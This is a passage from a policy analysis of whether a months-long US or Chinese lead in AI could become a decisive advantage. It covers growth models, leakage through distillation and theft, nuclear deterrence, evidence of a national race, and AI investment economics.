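The chance of a decisive advantage depends on how far ahead the leader can get, how long it stays there, and whether it can use its lead against a state with nuclear weapons.

### What a six-month lead is worth

Suppose a single number measures how capable an AI system is, and this number doubles every four months. A country with a six-month lead is one and a half doublings ahead, so its AI is 2^1.5, or about 2.8, times as capable as its rival's. Ten years later the ratio is still 2.8, because both countries' AI has kept doubling at the same rate.

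Growth might instead get faster as AI improves. In hyperbolic growth, capability is *k*/(*T* − *t*), where *t* is today's date, *T* is a fixed date in the future and *k* is a constant. Capability rises without limit as *t* approaches *T*. A follower six months behind has the capability the leader had six months ago. When the leader is *m* months from *T*, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's is therefore 1 + 6/*m*.

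| Growth | Leader's capability divided by the follower's |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 4 months | 2.8 at any time |
| Hyperbolic, 6 months before *T* | 2 |
| Hyperbolic, 1 month before *T* | 7 |
| Hyperbolic, a tenth of a month (3 days) before *T* | 61 |
| Either kind, once both have reached a ceiling | 1 |

Real growth always has a limit, so the leader eventually reaches a ceiling, and a follower on the same curve reaches it six months later. Suppose the ceiling is the level that the leader reaches three days before *T*. The leader is then 61 times as capable as the follower. That ratio falls to 31 after three months and 11 after five, and the two are level after six. The leader therefore has about five months to turn its temporary advantage into a permanent one, for example by disarming its rival or shutting down the rival's project.

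A six-month lead would be a useful edge for the United States if growth is steady, but it could briefly be overwhelming if growth is hyperbolic. People who agree that the United States is six months ahead can therefore disagree about whether the lead matters.

A lead can also become very large without hyperbolic growth. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that AI might just make AI research ten times faster. The leader would then make 60 months of ordinary progress in six months. If capability doubles every four months at the ordinary pace, that is 15 doublings, and the leader's AI would be about 33,000 times as capable as that of a follower who had not yet sped up.

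These ratios should not be taken too literally, because there is no agreed scale for intelligence. In Ord's example, the ratings of chess programs have risen in roughly a straight line, but the same progress looks exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. A ratio of 61 shows that a gap has grown, but not whether the AI could do a specific military task, such as finding a submarine.

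### Can AI research speed itself up?

Economists often model the process with the equation d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*, where *A* is capability and the left side is how fast it grows. If *r* is 1, growth is exponential. If *r* is above 1, it is hyperbolic, and an *r* of 2 gives exactly the curve in the table.

Ord objects that this treats improvement as continuous, whereas each AI system needs time to build the next. He calls this the generation time. If it can't fall below some minimum, capability can't become infinite by a fixed date, however much each generation improves on the last. In a 1985 example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, computers do the research that makes computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But if no doubling can take less than a month, growth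 settles at one doubling a month. A six-month lead then means having computers 64 times as fast, a ratio that is very large but stops growing.

Ord thinks there is very likely a limit to how fast AI can improve itself. An AI system can rewrite the software that surrounds it in seconds, but designing a better way to train models takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. The quick improvements would soon run out if the slow ones didn't keep up.

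Ord suggests that an intelligence explosion might begin at the pace of human research, accelerate as AI takes over the work, continue at a fast but steady rate, and finally level off. In that case, a six-month lead would start out modest, become enormous, and disappear once the follower reached the same level. But the leader and the follower might level off at different points. Ord lists several possible ceilings, including the limits of the chips, the algorithms, the training data and the AI that started the process. A country with worse chips might never catch up, while one that started later from a better design might overtake the leader.

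None of this shows that AI research is about to take off. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) try to estimate how close it is. They ask whether progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stayed the same. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score.

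Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress would just sustain itself if each additional point on a model's score added 15 percent to research productivity. On past experience, making AI training 1 percent more efficient raises the resulting model's score by about 0.065 points, which would then add about 1 percent to research productivity. They assume that 1 percent more research makes training another 1 percent more efficient, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have each roughly tripled every year. Above 15 percent per point, this loop accelerates, and below that it fades unless people add more researchers or chips.

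Cunningham and colleagues put the actual figure at about 9 percent per point. Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 points on the index since early 2025, when the researchers could find no clear benefit to engineers. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded. At 15 percent per point, the engineers would have been about nine times as productive. The researchers think four times is probably an exaggeration, so the true figure may be even lower than 9 percent.

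However, they think the return per point has been rising, and they don't rule out crossing the threshold soon. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with human researchers' decisions. The 2025 models' decisions beat the humans' half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview's did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026.

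Anthropic's own assessment in July 2026 was more cautious than one might expect from those numbers. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic reported that the model was not close to replacing the company's research scientists and engineers and did not cross its threshold for a dramatic acceleration caused by AI. Anthropic was judging its own product, but it has better information about its own research than anyone outside the company.

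### What could hold it back

Computing power is the most obvious bottleneck. According to an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, about 90 percent of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. A million AI researchers with good ideas would still have to share the same chips to test them. Some improved algorithms may also work only at a larger scale, so they would be of little use until more data centres were built. In that case the country with the most chips would have an advantage that better software couldn't remove, which is one reason governments care about export controls.

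Uneven automation is another problem. Suppose training a model consists of two processes that use equal amounts of computing power. If AI makes one of them a thousand times more efficient but can't improve the other, training still needs about half as much computing power as before. Progress would be rapid for a while and then stop until somebody improved the second process.

AI might also get much better at some kinds of work and not at others. Cunningham and colleagues think a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely, at least at first, in tasks where a computer can quickly check the answer, such as software and mathematics. A program that breaks into a computer is easy to test, whereas a method of tracking submarines has to be tested at sea. A short lead may therefore be worth more in cyberattacks than in most other kinds of warfare.

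Finally, local opposition to data centres could slow the United States more than a rival whose government can ignore it. Such opposition stopped at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

A government may not be able to tell which growth curve AI is following. Suppose AI's capability grows by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after. Ord shows that this pattern, which looks like the start of a hyperbola, can continue forever without reaching infinity. He argues that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion unless the observer already knows the curve's shape.

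*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by borrowing the idea of a reproduction number, which epidemiologists use to tell whether an outbreak will grow. If the number for AI research is above 1, each improvement leads to larger improvements in later generations. The number can be above 1 before anyone notices an acceleration, and AI can improve quickly while the number is below 1. The pace of progress alone is therefore poor evidence for or against an intelligence explosion.

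The existing evidence fits continued fast growth better than hyperbolic growth. But it doesn't rule out a period in which a lead of a few months becomes very large, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that small differences in technical skill between states could become large differences in power.

### How far behind the followers are

Most published comparisons put the leading Chinese developers months behind the leading American ones. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had taken an average of seven months since 2023 to match the best American scores on its index, with a range of 4 to 14 months. With a doubling time of four months, a seven-month lag means trailing by a factor of about 3.4.

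Other comparisons are between open models, which anyone can download, and closed ones, which companies keep on their own servers. In October 2025 Epoch AI put the best open models about three months behind the best closed ones. That December the UK's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to eight months. The best Chinese models are mostly open and the best American ones are closed, so these estimates partly reflect the gap between the two countries.

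In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation compared several DeepSeek models with American ones. The American models scored higher on almost every test. Their lead was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

These figures predate most 2026 models, so the gap may have changed since. They also cover only released models, so an American laboratory with a much stronger private model would have a longer lead than the tests show. Developers can also train a model to do well on familiar tests, which makes a follower look closer than it is.

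A follower that matches the leader's test scores may still have much less AI to use. If two countries have equally good models but one has five times as many chips, it can run five times as many copies. That would be a considerable advantage in research or in war, and it would last as long as the difference in chips.

### How a lead leaks

Followers can avoid rediscovering everything themselves by using distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy its abilities cheaply. The follower sends the leader's model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill Claude through more than 16 million exchanges.

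Distillation works much better for catching up than for overtaking, because the follower needs a stronger model to learn from. The leader can prevent distillation by keeping its best model private, but then it loses the revenue from selling access to that model, which helps pay for the next generation of chips.

Theft of a model's weights is more serious. The weights are the numbers that a model learns during training, and anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model. The thief gets all of the model's abilities at once without paying to train it. However, the stolen model begins to go out of date immediately, so the thief must either steal the next one or learn to make its own. The leader's research methods would be more useful than its weights for learning to make one.

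Some of those methods spread without theft. Researchers publish papers, change employers and talk to each other, and companies release models that anyone can study. A government can restrict all of this, but its own researchers would then learn less from one another.

The effect of theft depends on the growth curve. Suppose a follower who would otherwise be six months behind steals each new model a month after the leader finishes it, cutting the effective lead to one month. If capability doubles every four months, theft reduces the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's from 2.8 to about 1.2, which is hardly an advantage. If growth is hyperbolic, theft reduces the ratio one month before *T* from 7 to 2, but three days before *T* the leader is still 11 times as capable.

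Rendall and colleagues mention analysts who think espionage could make any advantage short-lived. That is probably right if progress stays near its present pace. But during a fast intelligence explosion, a rival would have to steal the model within days to stay close, just when the leader had the most reason to tighten security.

### Finding and destroying the weapons

Even a leader with vastly better AI would face other countries' nuclear weapons. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, scholars at the Carnegie Endowment, told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that the stakes of the AI competition depend largely on whether nuclear deterrence survives. The leader can't impose its will on a nuclear power if deterrence holds, but it could dominate if AI undermines deterrence.

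James Fearon expects deterrence to survive ("One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, 2025). North Korea has 7 percent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion. America has thousands more warheads but hasn't persuaded North Korea to stop building more.

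Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger one. An economic boom created by AI would therefore not let a country conquer a nuclear-armed rival. To do that, it would need to destroy the rival's weapons before they could be used or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets.

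Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could do the first of these with better sensors and huge numbers of tiny drones. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes how sensors might improve enough. In its scenario, AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030, so by 2040 scientists have made a century of progress at the old rate. The United States plans to build 12 Columbia-class submarines. Before the last one first went to sea, sensing technology would already be 50 years ahead of what had been expected by the end of that submarine's service life.

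This is an illustration, not a forecast, but it describes a real weakness. A navy has to choose a submarine's design decades before it retires the boat and can't make an existing hull much quieter in six months.

Fearon replies that an attacker who can find the submarines must still destroy all of them at about the same time, along with truck-mounted missile launchers, bombers that may be in the air, and any hidden stores of weapons. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to perform as planned, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation.

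Destroying an entire nuclear arsenal would require near-perfect reliability. Suppose a country has 100 separate nuclear launchers, and an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 100 is only 37 percent. It falls to 5 percent if the figure for each launcher is 97 percent, and rises to about 90 percent if the figure is 99.9 percent. Even then, a single surviving submarine could carry enough warheads to destroy many cities. Without a realistic test, the attacker wouldn't know which figure was right.

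The defender can make the attack even harder with decoys. Fearon cites the RAND analyst Edward Geist, who argues that combining data from many sensors into one reliable picture of an enemy's forces may be too hard for any computer. Better AI can't recover information that the sensors never collected, and it can't predict where a launcher will go next if its commander decides by tossing a coin in private.

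Aschenbrenner's plan partly addresses the reliability problem, because an attacker with billions of drones could send many to each target. But Fearon stresses that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm becomes useful only after people have set up factories and made thousands of decisions about production, training and tactics. Ding found similar delays with earlier technologies, though Aschenbrenner expects robots to shorten this one.

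Lack of time seems to be the biggest weakness in the argument for a disarming strike. A state with a six-month lead might have overwhelmingly better AI for only a few months. In that time, it would have to invent the sensors and weapons, build them, deploy them around the world and use them, without its rival noticing and responding. A state several years ahead would have a much better chance.

Experts disagree about whether the first state would gain a lasting decisive advantage. Govind Pimpale argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) that a large AI lead could allow one nuclear power to disarm another. A commentary published by LawAI, a legal research institute, accepts that Aschenbrenner could be right but suggests that nuclear arsenals might be quite resistant to AI.

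### Missile defence and command systems

A leader could instead try to stop the missiles after launch. Fearon doubts that any country could build a nearly perfect shield, again because it couldn't test one against a full-scale attack. He adds that even a perfect shield would not be enough, because a rival could deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. It could smuggle small bombs into the leader's country, as criminals smuggle drugs, or hide them on the seabed or in remote orbits.

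A superintelligent AI might find the smuggled bombs too, but that would be another job the leader had to do almost perfectly. The leader would have to watch every port and coastline as well as the sky, and start before the rival had moved anything into place.

Cyberattacks on command systems look more promising, because they need no new factories. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* raises the possibility that superintelligence would provide a "wonder weapon" able to override cyber defences and disable an enemy's command and control. But Fearon points out that disabling a command system doesn't destroy the weapons. The victim could eventually repair the system, so the attacker would still have to bomb the weapons or overthrow the government. States can also protect these systems by keeping them off outside networks.

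Fearon admits he has no good defence against an AI that could brainwash or blackmail national leaders or the people in charge of the weapons. He adds that a world with such an AI might have bigger problems than nuclear weapons. Such manipulation may be a more realistic threat than perfect missile defence, since spies have long used blackmail. But the attacker would need to be sure it had reached everyone who could order a launch.

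Hendrycks and his co-authors worry more about the pace of invention than about any one weapon, so countermeasures to known threats don't fully answer their concern. Fearon compares this kind of argument to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go along. If a superintelligence can do anything physics allows, he argues, no defence against it can be planned. He adds that racing to build one would then make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with such power.

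His reply works better against advocates of racing than against Hendrycks, who wants to stop every state from gaining that power. It shows how much of the argument that the advantage would be decisive depends on abilities nobody can describe, though it doesn't rule out the extreme case.

A lead of a few months looks unlikely to give one state lasting control over every nuclear power. Fearon's argument applies better to some countries than others, because it assumes that a state has spread out and hidden its weapons well enough to survive an attack. That is easier for Russia, with its huge territory and large arsenal, than for a country with a few dozen warheads. The leading state might therefore be able to disarm some nuclear states but not others, which would give it frightening power but would not meet the definition of a decisive advantage.

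### The fear of a disarming strike

Leaders may act on an advantage that doesn't exist. Fearon mentions Poseidon, Russia's very long-range, nuclear-powered torpedo. Russian worries about American missile defences seem to have contributed to the project, although those defences have never come close to being able to stop Russia's whole arsenal.

In another chapter of the same volume, Karl Mueller, like Mazarr, stresses the importance of leaders' beliefs. Also in that volume, Miles Brundage warns that a state that thought its deterrent was about to fail might feel an overwhelming need to strike first. An earlier RAND paper raised a similar concern. According to the news report *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability* (2018), the paper described AI-controlled doomsday machines as unlikely and identified the main danger as AI encouraging people to take catastrophic risks.

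Sarah Kreps concludes that a faster race might be safer. She thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when governments know little about each other's abilities, and that a quick and open race would shorten it. But states that fear for their survival are unlikely to be open. If Ord is right about how little measurements can reveal, even a government that shared all its test results might not be able to show its rivals that no intelligence explosion was coming.

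The same uncertainty affects the two sides differently. Suppose both believe that an American disarming strike on China would have a 10 percent chance of success. A sane American president would never order it, because it would probably fail and might cost millions of American lives. But China's leaders might consider a 10 percent chance of losing their deterrent intolerable, especially if they expected the figure to rise.

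They could respond fairly safely by building more decoys and better-hidden launchers. They could also prepare to launch at the first sign of an attack, or let a machine make part of the decision. Rendall and colleagues think automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. A false alarm could then start the war that the weapons were meant to prevent, even if no AI had been able to find a submarine.

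## Are the United States and China racing, and is this a wartime economy?

China's leaders would have more reason to fear a disarming strike if the American government were trying to build superintelligence. Public records can partly show whether it is, and whether China's government is doing the same.

Four signs would point to a race between these two governments: their leaders name superintelligence as a goal, spend public money on reaching it, keep the work secret, and speed up when the other side advances. A race need not show all four. NASA did much of its work in the open after John F. Kennedy announced the Moon landing as a goal in 1961, and the Manhattan Project received plenty of public money without a publicly stated goal.

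### Declared goals

The clearest official American proposal for a race came in 2024, when the first item in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Recommendations* was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The commission wanted Congress to provide multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and wanted the project to have a "DX Rating", the Pentagon's highest priority for orders. Suppliers must fill DX-rated orders before any others. According to Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China*, the commission offered no specific funding plans.

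The commission can only advise Congress, and its attention has since moved elsewhere. A year later it put a new agency for export controls and sanctions at the top of its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025). Its most ambitious technological goal that year was "Quantum First" by 2030, as The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress* reported. The commission feared that China could gain an irreversible advantage by coming first in quantum computing, and others make much the same argument about superintelligence.

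The commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on 18 November, devotes a chapter to China's attempt to control every layer of AI technology, from chips to models. Radio Free Asia's summary of the 30 new recommendations, *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), mentions no AGI programme. The commission now wants independent security reviews of Chinese open models in sensitive uses. It also wants companies that export advanced AI chips to China to certify that their sales won't use up manufacturing capacity that American buyers need.

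Trump often talks about a race but has not said what would count as winning it. His administration called its July 2025 action plan *Winning the Race*. Much of the plan concerns lighter regulation, faster permits for data centres and exports of American AI, and it creates no project to build superintelligence.

The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, sounds closer to one. It directs the Department of Energy to combine supercomputers, scientific data and AI models in a single research platform. A passage of the order quoted in Banyan Hill's *The Manhattan Project for AI Is Finally Here* calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". Banyan Hill, which publishes an investment newsletter, presents superintelligence as one of the mission's aims. But the passage it quotes is about using AI to speed up science and about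 "global technology dominance", which a country could pursue without trying to build superintelligence.

Trump's language became stronger in the autumn of 2026. In his speech to the United Nations on 22 September, quoted in RedState's *Trump* (2026), he promised to encourage AI and not rein it in. A week later he said the race with China would have a winner and a loser, with no second place. MK's *Назван исход гонки в ИИ по версии Трампа* (2026) points out that he gave no deadline or conditions for winning. As explained earlier, his claims to lead the world in "super intelligence" are only about AI in general.

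On 4 October Trump also announced a "Super Intelligence Force". The Director of National Intelligence leads it, with colleagues from the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office. RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026) describes its task as coordinating the government's work on AI. So far it looks more like a committee than a national project, though it could become one.

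In April 2023 China's Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which American readers often translate as artificial general intelligence (AGI). The phrase can also mean just general-purpose AI, such as the chatbots that had recently become popular. The Politburo did not explain which it meant.

The "AI Plus" policy, which China's State Council published in August 2025, is much more specific. The council wants adoption of AI devices and agents to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The policy covers science, industry, consumer goods, public services, government and international cooperation. These are targets for using AI widely, as in Ding's theory of diffusion, and a country could meet them without building superintelligence.

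Chinese company heads are more ambitious. At a conference in September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called superintelligence the ultimate goal and AGI a stage on the way to it. NBC News reported the following month that such talk was drawing attention in the United States. Wu was speaking for a company that sells cloud computing, so his speech is poor evidence of what the government wants. Rendall and colleagues see no clear public sign that the government is racing.

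Xi Jinping's public statements sound almost like the opposite of Trump's. "AI development should not be a solo performance by a single country," he told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He later proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS countries. In September, when the White House announced a channel for discussing AI incidents, Guo Jiakun of the Chinese foreign ministry replied that Beijing was ready for dialogue. These statements don't prove that China would show restraint if it were ahead, since a country that is behind has an interest in persuading the leader to share.

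### Public money

Neither government has published a budget for building superintelligence. Most of the American money comes from companies. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon plan $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to Financial Times figures reported by Tom's Hardware (2026). The Pentagon's 2025 contracts with Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI were worth up to $200 million each, for a total of at most $800 million, or about 0.1% of that planned spending.

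China's government puts more public money into the industry, especially into making chips. In 2024 it set up its third national chip fund with 344 billion yuan, or about $48 billion. The four American companies plan to spend that much in 24 days. The comparison understates Chinese state support, because provinces, cities and state banks also invest, but it shows how much of the American effort is privately funded.

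The Harrises cited a Chinese announcement of 1 trillion yuan as a sign of rivalry. They probably meant a pledge by the state-owned Bank of China to provide at least that much finance over five years to companies throughout the AI supply chain. Borrowers would have to repay much of it, and a loan to a factory that makes robots or power equipment is weak evidence that China is racing to build superintelligence.

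In a report published on 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) calls the release of Chinese open models a deliberate strategy, backed by state policy and capital, to make other countries dependent on China. Its main comparison is with the telecommunications company Huawei, whose cheap equipment spread through American networks before Washington decided to remove it at great expense.

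If the committee is right, Beijing is spending public money to win customers. That is serious competition, and American companies could lose their markets to subsidised rivals whether or not anyone calls it a race. But a government that expected superintelligence to decide everything within a few years would have little reason to worry about who supplied chatbots to foreign firms in the meantime.

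*Two Loops*, a March 2026 working paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes a similar industrial strategy. Chinese factories use open models in production, which generates data for building better industrial AI. Because open models need less computing power to run, this process depends less and less on having the best chips. *Two Loops* therefore warns that the United States could limit China's training of large models and still fall behind in factories.

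A US commission reported in November that China's People's Liberation Army was seeking Nvidia's best chips to develop military AI, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026). This doesn't show that the army is pursuing superintelligence, because armies have many other uses for AI, from planning supplies to finding targets.

The same report found that China was still far behind in computing power. In October 2025, Rice had expected China to soon have more capacity for training AI than the United States. RedState cites the number of data centres, 376 in China and roughly 5,000 in the United States, to support Trump's claim that the United States is leading. That measure is crude because one data centre can hold a thousand times as many chips as another. The commission's comparison of chips and chip factories is better evidence.

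### Secrecy

Nuclear weapons produced extreme secrecy almost from the start. In 1946 Congress passed a law that treated information about how to build them as secret from the moment anyone discovered it, even a private researcher. No comparable law covers AI. American companies sell access to very capable models, and researchers still publish many of their methods.

China looks even less secretive in one respect, since its companies give away many of their best models. If Beijing thought the next model could decide who dominated the world, it would hardly let a company release it online. But a follower has little to lose from openness, because its models are not the most advanced and free distribution wins it users. It would be a better sign of a change if Chinese companies suddenly kept their strongest models private as they approached the American level.

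Security around AI has tightened somewhat in both countries. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, which suggests that the authorities regard these people as valuable and worry about losing secrets. American laboratories have also increased their security. Still, Rendall and colleagues see nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race.

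### Speeding up in response

The United States comes closest to racing on this test, even if its government isn't running a laboratory of its own. The Trump administration repeatedly cites competition with China as a reason to build faster and regulate less. After his September summit with Xi, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

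Other American decisions don't fit. Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on the sale of powerful chips to China, which would be strange if the two countries were racing for world domination. The debate over these sales is also unlike a wartime one, since nobody in Washington in 1944 was debating whether to sell uranium to Germany. The policy was still unsettled on 2 December 2026, when Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds published Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026). They describe a choice between making deals with Beijing and enforcing the controls strictly, and they expect something in between.

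China has also sped up, at least in chips. MK reports that it began developing its own faster after the United States restricted exports of Nvidia's. However, any country might do this after losing access to an important import, whatever it believed about superintelligence. Evidence of a race would have to show China redirecting its own AI research towards the same goal in response to American progress.

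Several American companies are racing each other to build superintelligence, and their government encourages them and removes obstacles. China's government is trying to make its own chips and spread AI through its economy. The two states are competing, but the public evidence doesn't show two national projects to build superintelligence.

### How far documents can settle it

China's public documents are good evidence that most of its official effort goes into using AI, but weaker evidence that no small project has a different aim. AI Plus can work only if thousands of provincial officials and company managers know what Beijing wants, so the government has to publish its aims. A research project at one institute would be easier to keep secret because far fewer people need to know about it, though a large project would be hard to hide.

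Material that foreign analysts relied on was also disappearing from Chinese websites more often, so in 2024 the US-China commission recommended a permanent archive of those sites. In August 2026 U.S. Senators Jon Husted and Mark Warner introduced the *China AI Power Report Act*, which would require an official report on China's strength in AI. The bill suggests that they don't think Congress has an adequate picture of it.

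The public record on the American side has gaps too. In 2025 the commission put a recommendation about competition in AI and other advanced technologies in a classified annex. It may have renewed its call for an AGI project there, or asked for something different. The House committee's report on Chinese models also has a classified annex.

Even perfect knowledge of both countries' current plans would not tell us for long whether they are racing. A battleship takes years to build and can do little except fight, but a government that already has large data centres could switch them within weeks from serving customers to training a new model. The absence of a race in 2026 is therefore less reassuring than the absence of a naval race would have been in 1906.

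### How large a war effort would be

Rice's phrase "a wartime economy" can be tested separately from the question of a race, because a country can mobilise its economy without a rival doing the same. In a wartime economy, war takes a large share of the country's output, and the state decides who gets scarce materials. The state also suspends ordinary market rules on matters such as prices and profits, and the public pays for most of the war through taxes and government borrowing.

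The United States met every part of this definition in the Second World War. Officials stopped civilian car production in February 1942, rationed petrol and sugar, and controlled prices. They allocated steel, copper and aluminium among manufacturers. The government paid for about two-thirds of new factory construction and taxed profits above a normal level at up to 95 percent.

The $725 billion that the four largest companies plan to spend is about 2.3 percent of the roughly $32 trillion the American economy will produce in 2026. For the older projects, a 2009 comparison by Deborah Stine of the Congressional Research Service gives the share of national output in the year of heaviest spending.

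| Effort | Share of US output in the peak year | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| All defence, Second World War | About 37 percent | Taxpayers and buyers of war bonds |
| Manhattan Project | About 0.4 percent | The federal government |
| Apollo programme | About 0.4 percent | The federal government |
| Four companies' capital spending, 2026 plans | About 2.3 percent | Shareholders, lenders and customers |

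As a share of the economy, the companies' planned spending is more than five times that of either the Manhattan Project or Apollo at its height, but only about one-sixteenth that of the American war effort. The spending figure is approximate because it includes data centres abroad and some warehouses and other buildings unrelated to AI, and leaves out companies such as OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

The spending is therefore larger than the Manhattan Project's but far smaller than that of a whole wartime economy. The British railway boom of the 1840s is a closer comparison. Railway construction took around 7 percent of national income in 1847, about three times the share in the table. Private investors paid for it because they hoped to get rich, and many lost their money.

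### Who gives the orders

The president could do much more to direct the industry. Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy* describes the president's powers under the Defense Production Act, a vague law that Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War. It lets the president commandeer goods, services and infrastructure for national security, or make the Departments of Defense and Energy priority customers. The DX rating that the commission wanted is part of this system. There is little public sign that the government has used it to put AI data centres ahead of other buyers.

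The government has used several milder powers:

- It converted about $8.9 billion of grants into a stake of roughly 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025.
- It used emergency powers to keep a Michigan coal plant open after its owner had planned to close it.
- It has offered federal land for data centres and shortened environmental reviews.
- It lent $1 billion towards restarting a reactor at Three Mile Island, which will supply power to Microsoft.

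The Intel stake and the coal plant order are the most warlike measures, because in both cases the state interfered directly with a private business. Energy Department officials justified the order by citing the risk of power shortages, to which data centres contribute. But the government hasn't rationed household electricity to leave more for AI companies.

The commission suggested making chip exporters show that their sales wouldn't displace American orders. That would be a small step toward wartime allocation, but it would apply only to exports to China, and sellers could otherwise choose their customers.

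The government can't guarantee that companies will be able to build data centres, and local opposition has already stopped some projects. In November 2026, amid complaints about electricity, water and the effect on local economies, Trump tried to persuade governors, without giving orders as Franklin Roosevelt's war administrators could. He wrote that data centres were "GOLD" and that "only foolish leadership will say 'NO' to the riches they bring".

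The treatment of profits is an even bigger difference. In the 1940s, companies accepted state control and heavy taxes in return for war contracts, whereas AI companies have kept their profits and their freedom to decide what to build. If Rice is right that the government is bending the rules of capitalism, it is mostly doing so in the companies' favour. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that AI companies use comparisons with Apollo and the Manhattan Project to seek ambitious and unconditional government support. It adds that promoting national monopolies doesn't necessarily make a country competitive.

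### Do taxpayers carry the risk?

The United States has no general guarantee of AI companies' profits, although Belshaw summarises Rice as saying that American taxpayers guarantee them. If a data centre earns too little, investors in Google or Meta lose money, and the Treasury doesn't repay them.

In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the federal government might provide a "backstop" for the borrowing that pays for data centres. She withdrew the remark after heavy criticism, and Altman said that OpenAI did not want government guarantees for its data centres. Sacks, the White House adviser, promised no federal bailout for AI, arguing that if one leading company failed, others would take its place.

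Taxpayers do help in smaller ways. A 2025 tax law lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment at once instead of over several years. Suppose a company buys servers for $100 and pays tax at 21 percent. It saves $21 in the first year, compared with $4.20 a year for five years if it spreads the cost evenly. The total is the same, but the company gets the money sooner, which is worth about $2 at an interest rate of 5 percent. That subsidy, about 2 percent of the purchase price, doesn't protect the company if the servers turn out to be useless.

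Public loans, such as the one for Three Mile Island, put taxpayers' money at risk. So do the tax exemptions that many states give data centres, because a state loses the revenue whether or not the promised jobs appear. Electricity customers may also have to pay for power lines and generators built for a data centre that closes early.

Rice's better point is in his title, *AI Is Too Big to Fail*. If a collapse would do enough damage, the government might rescue the industry despite what Sacks promised in 2025. In 2008 it rescued banks that had no formal right to most of the help they received. Lenders who expect a rescue will charge AI companies less interest, so taxpayers can carry part of the risk before the government commits to a rescue. But Sacks's argument is stronger for AI than for banks. A failed bank can bring down others that lent to it, while competitors can buy a failed AI company's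 models and data centres and hire its engineers.

The risk therefore depends partly on where the money comes from. A company that pays for data centres from its own profits can waste a great deal without causing a financial crisis. If banks, insurers and pension funds lend heavily against chips that may be out of date in a few years, the government will find it much harder not to intervene.

### If the investment collapses

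Rice wrote that without AI investment the United States would probably already have been in a recession. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of American growth in the first half of 2025. This supports Rice less than it seems to, because companies import many of the chips and servers, and imports don't add to American output. Without the AI boom, interest rates and electricity prices might also have been lower, and other industries might have invested more.

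If the four companies halved their planned spending, they would cut demand by about 1.1 percent of national output. Assuming for illustration that half of that money would have gone on imports, American output would fall by a little under 0.6 percent from the direct effect alone. That could tip a weak economy into recession but would not destroy a healthy one.

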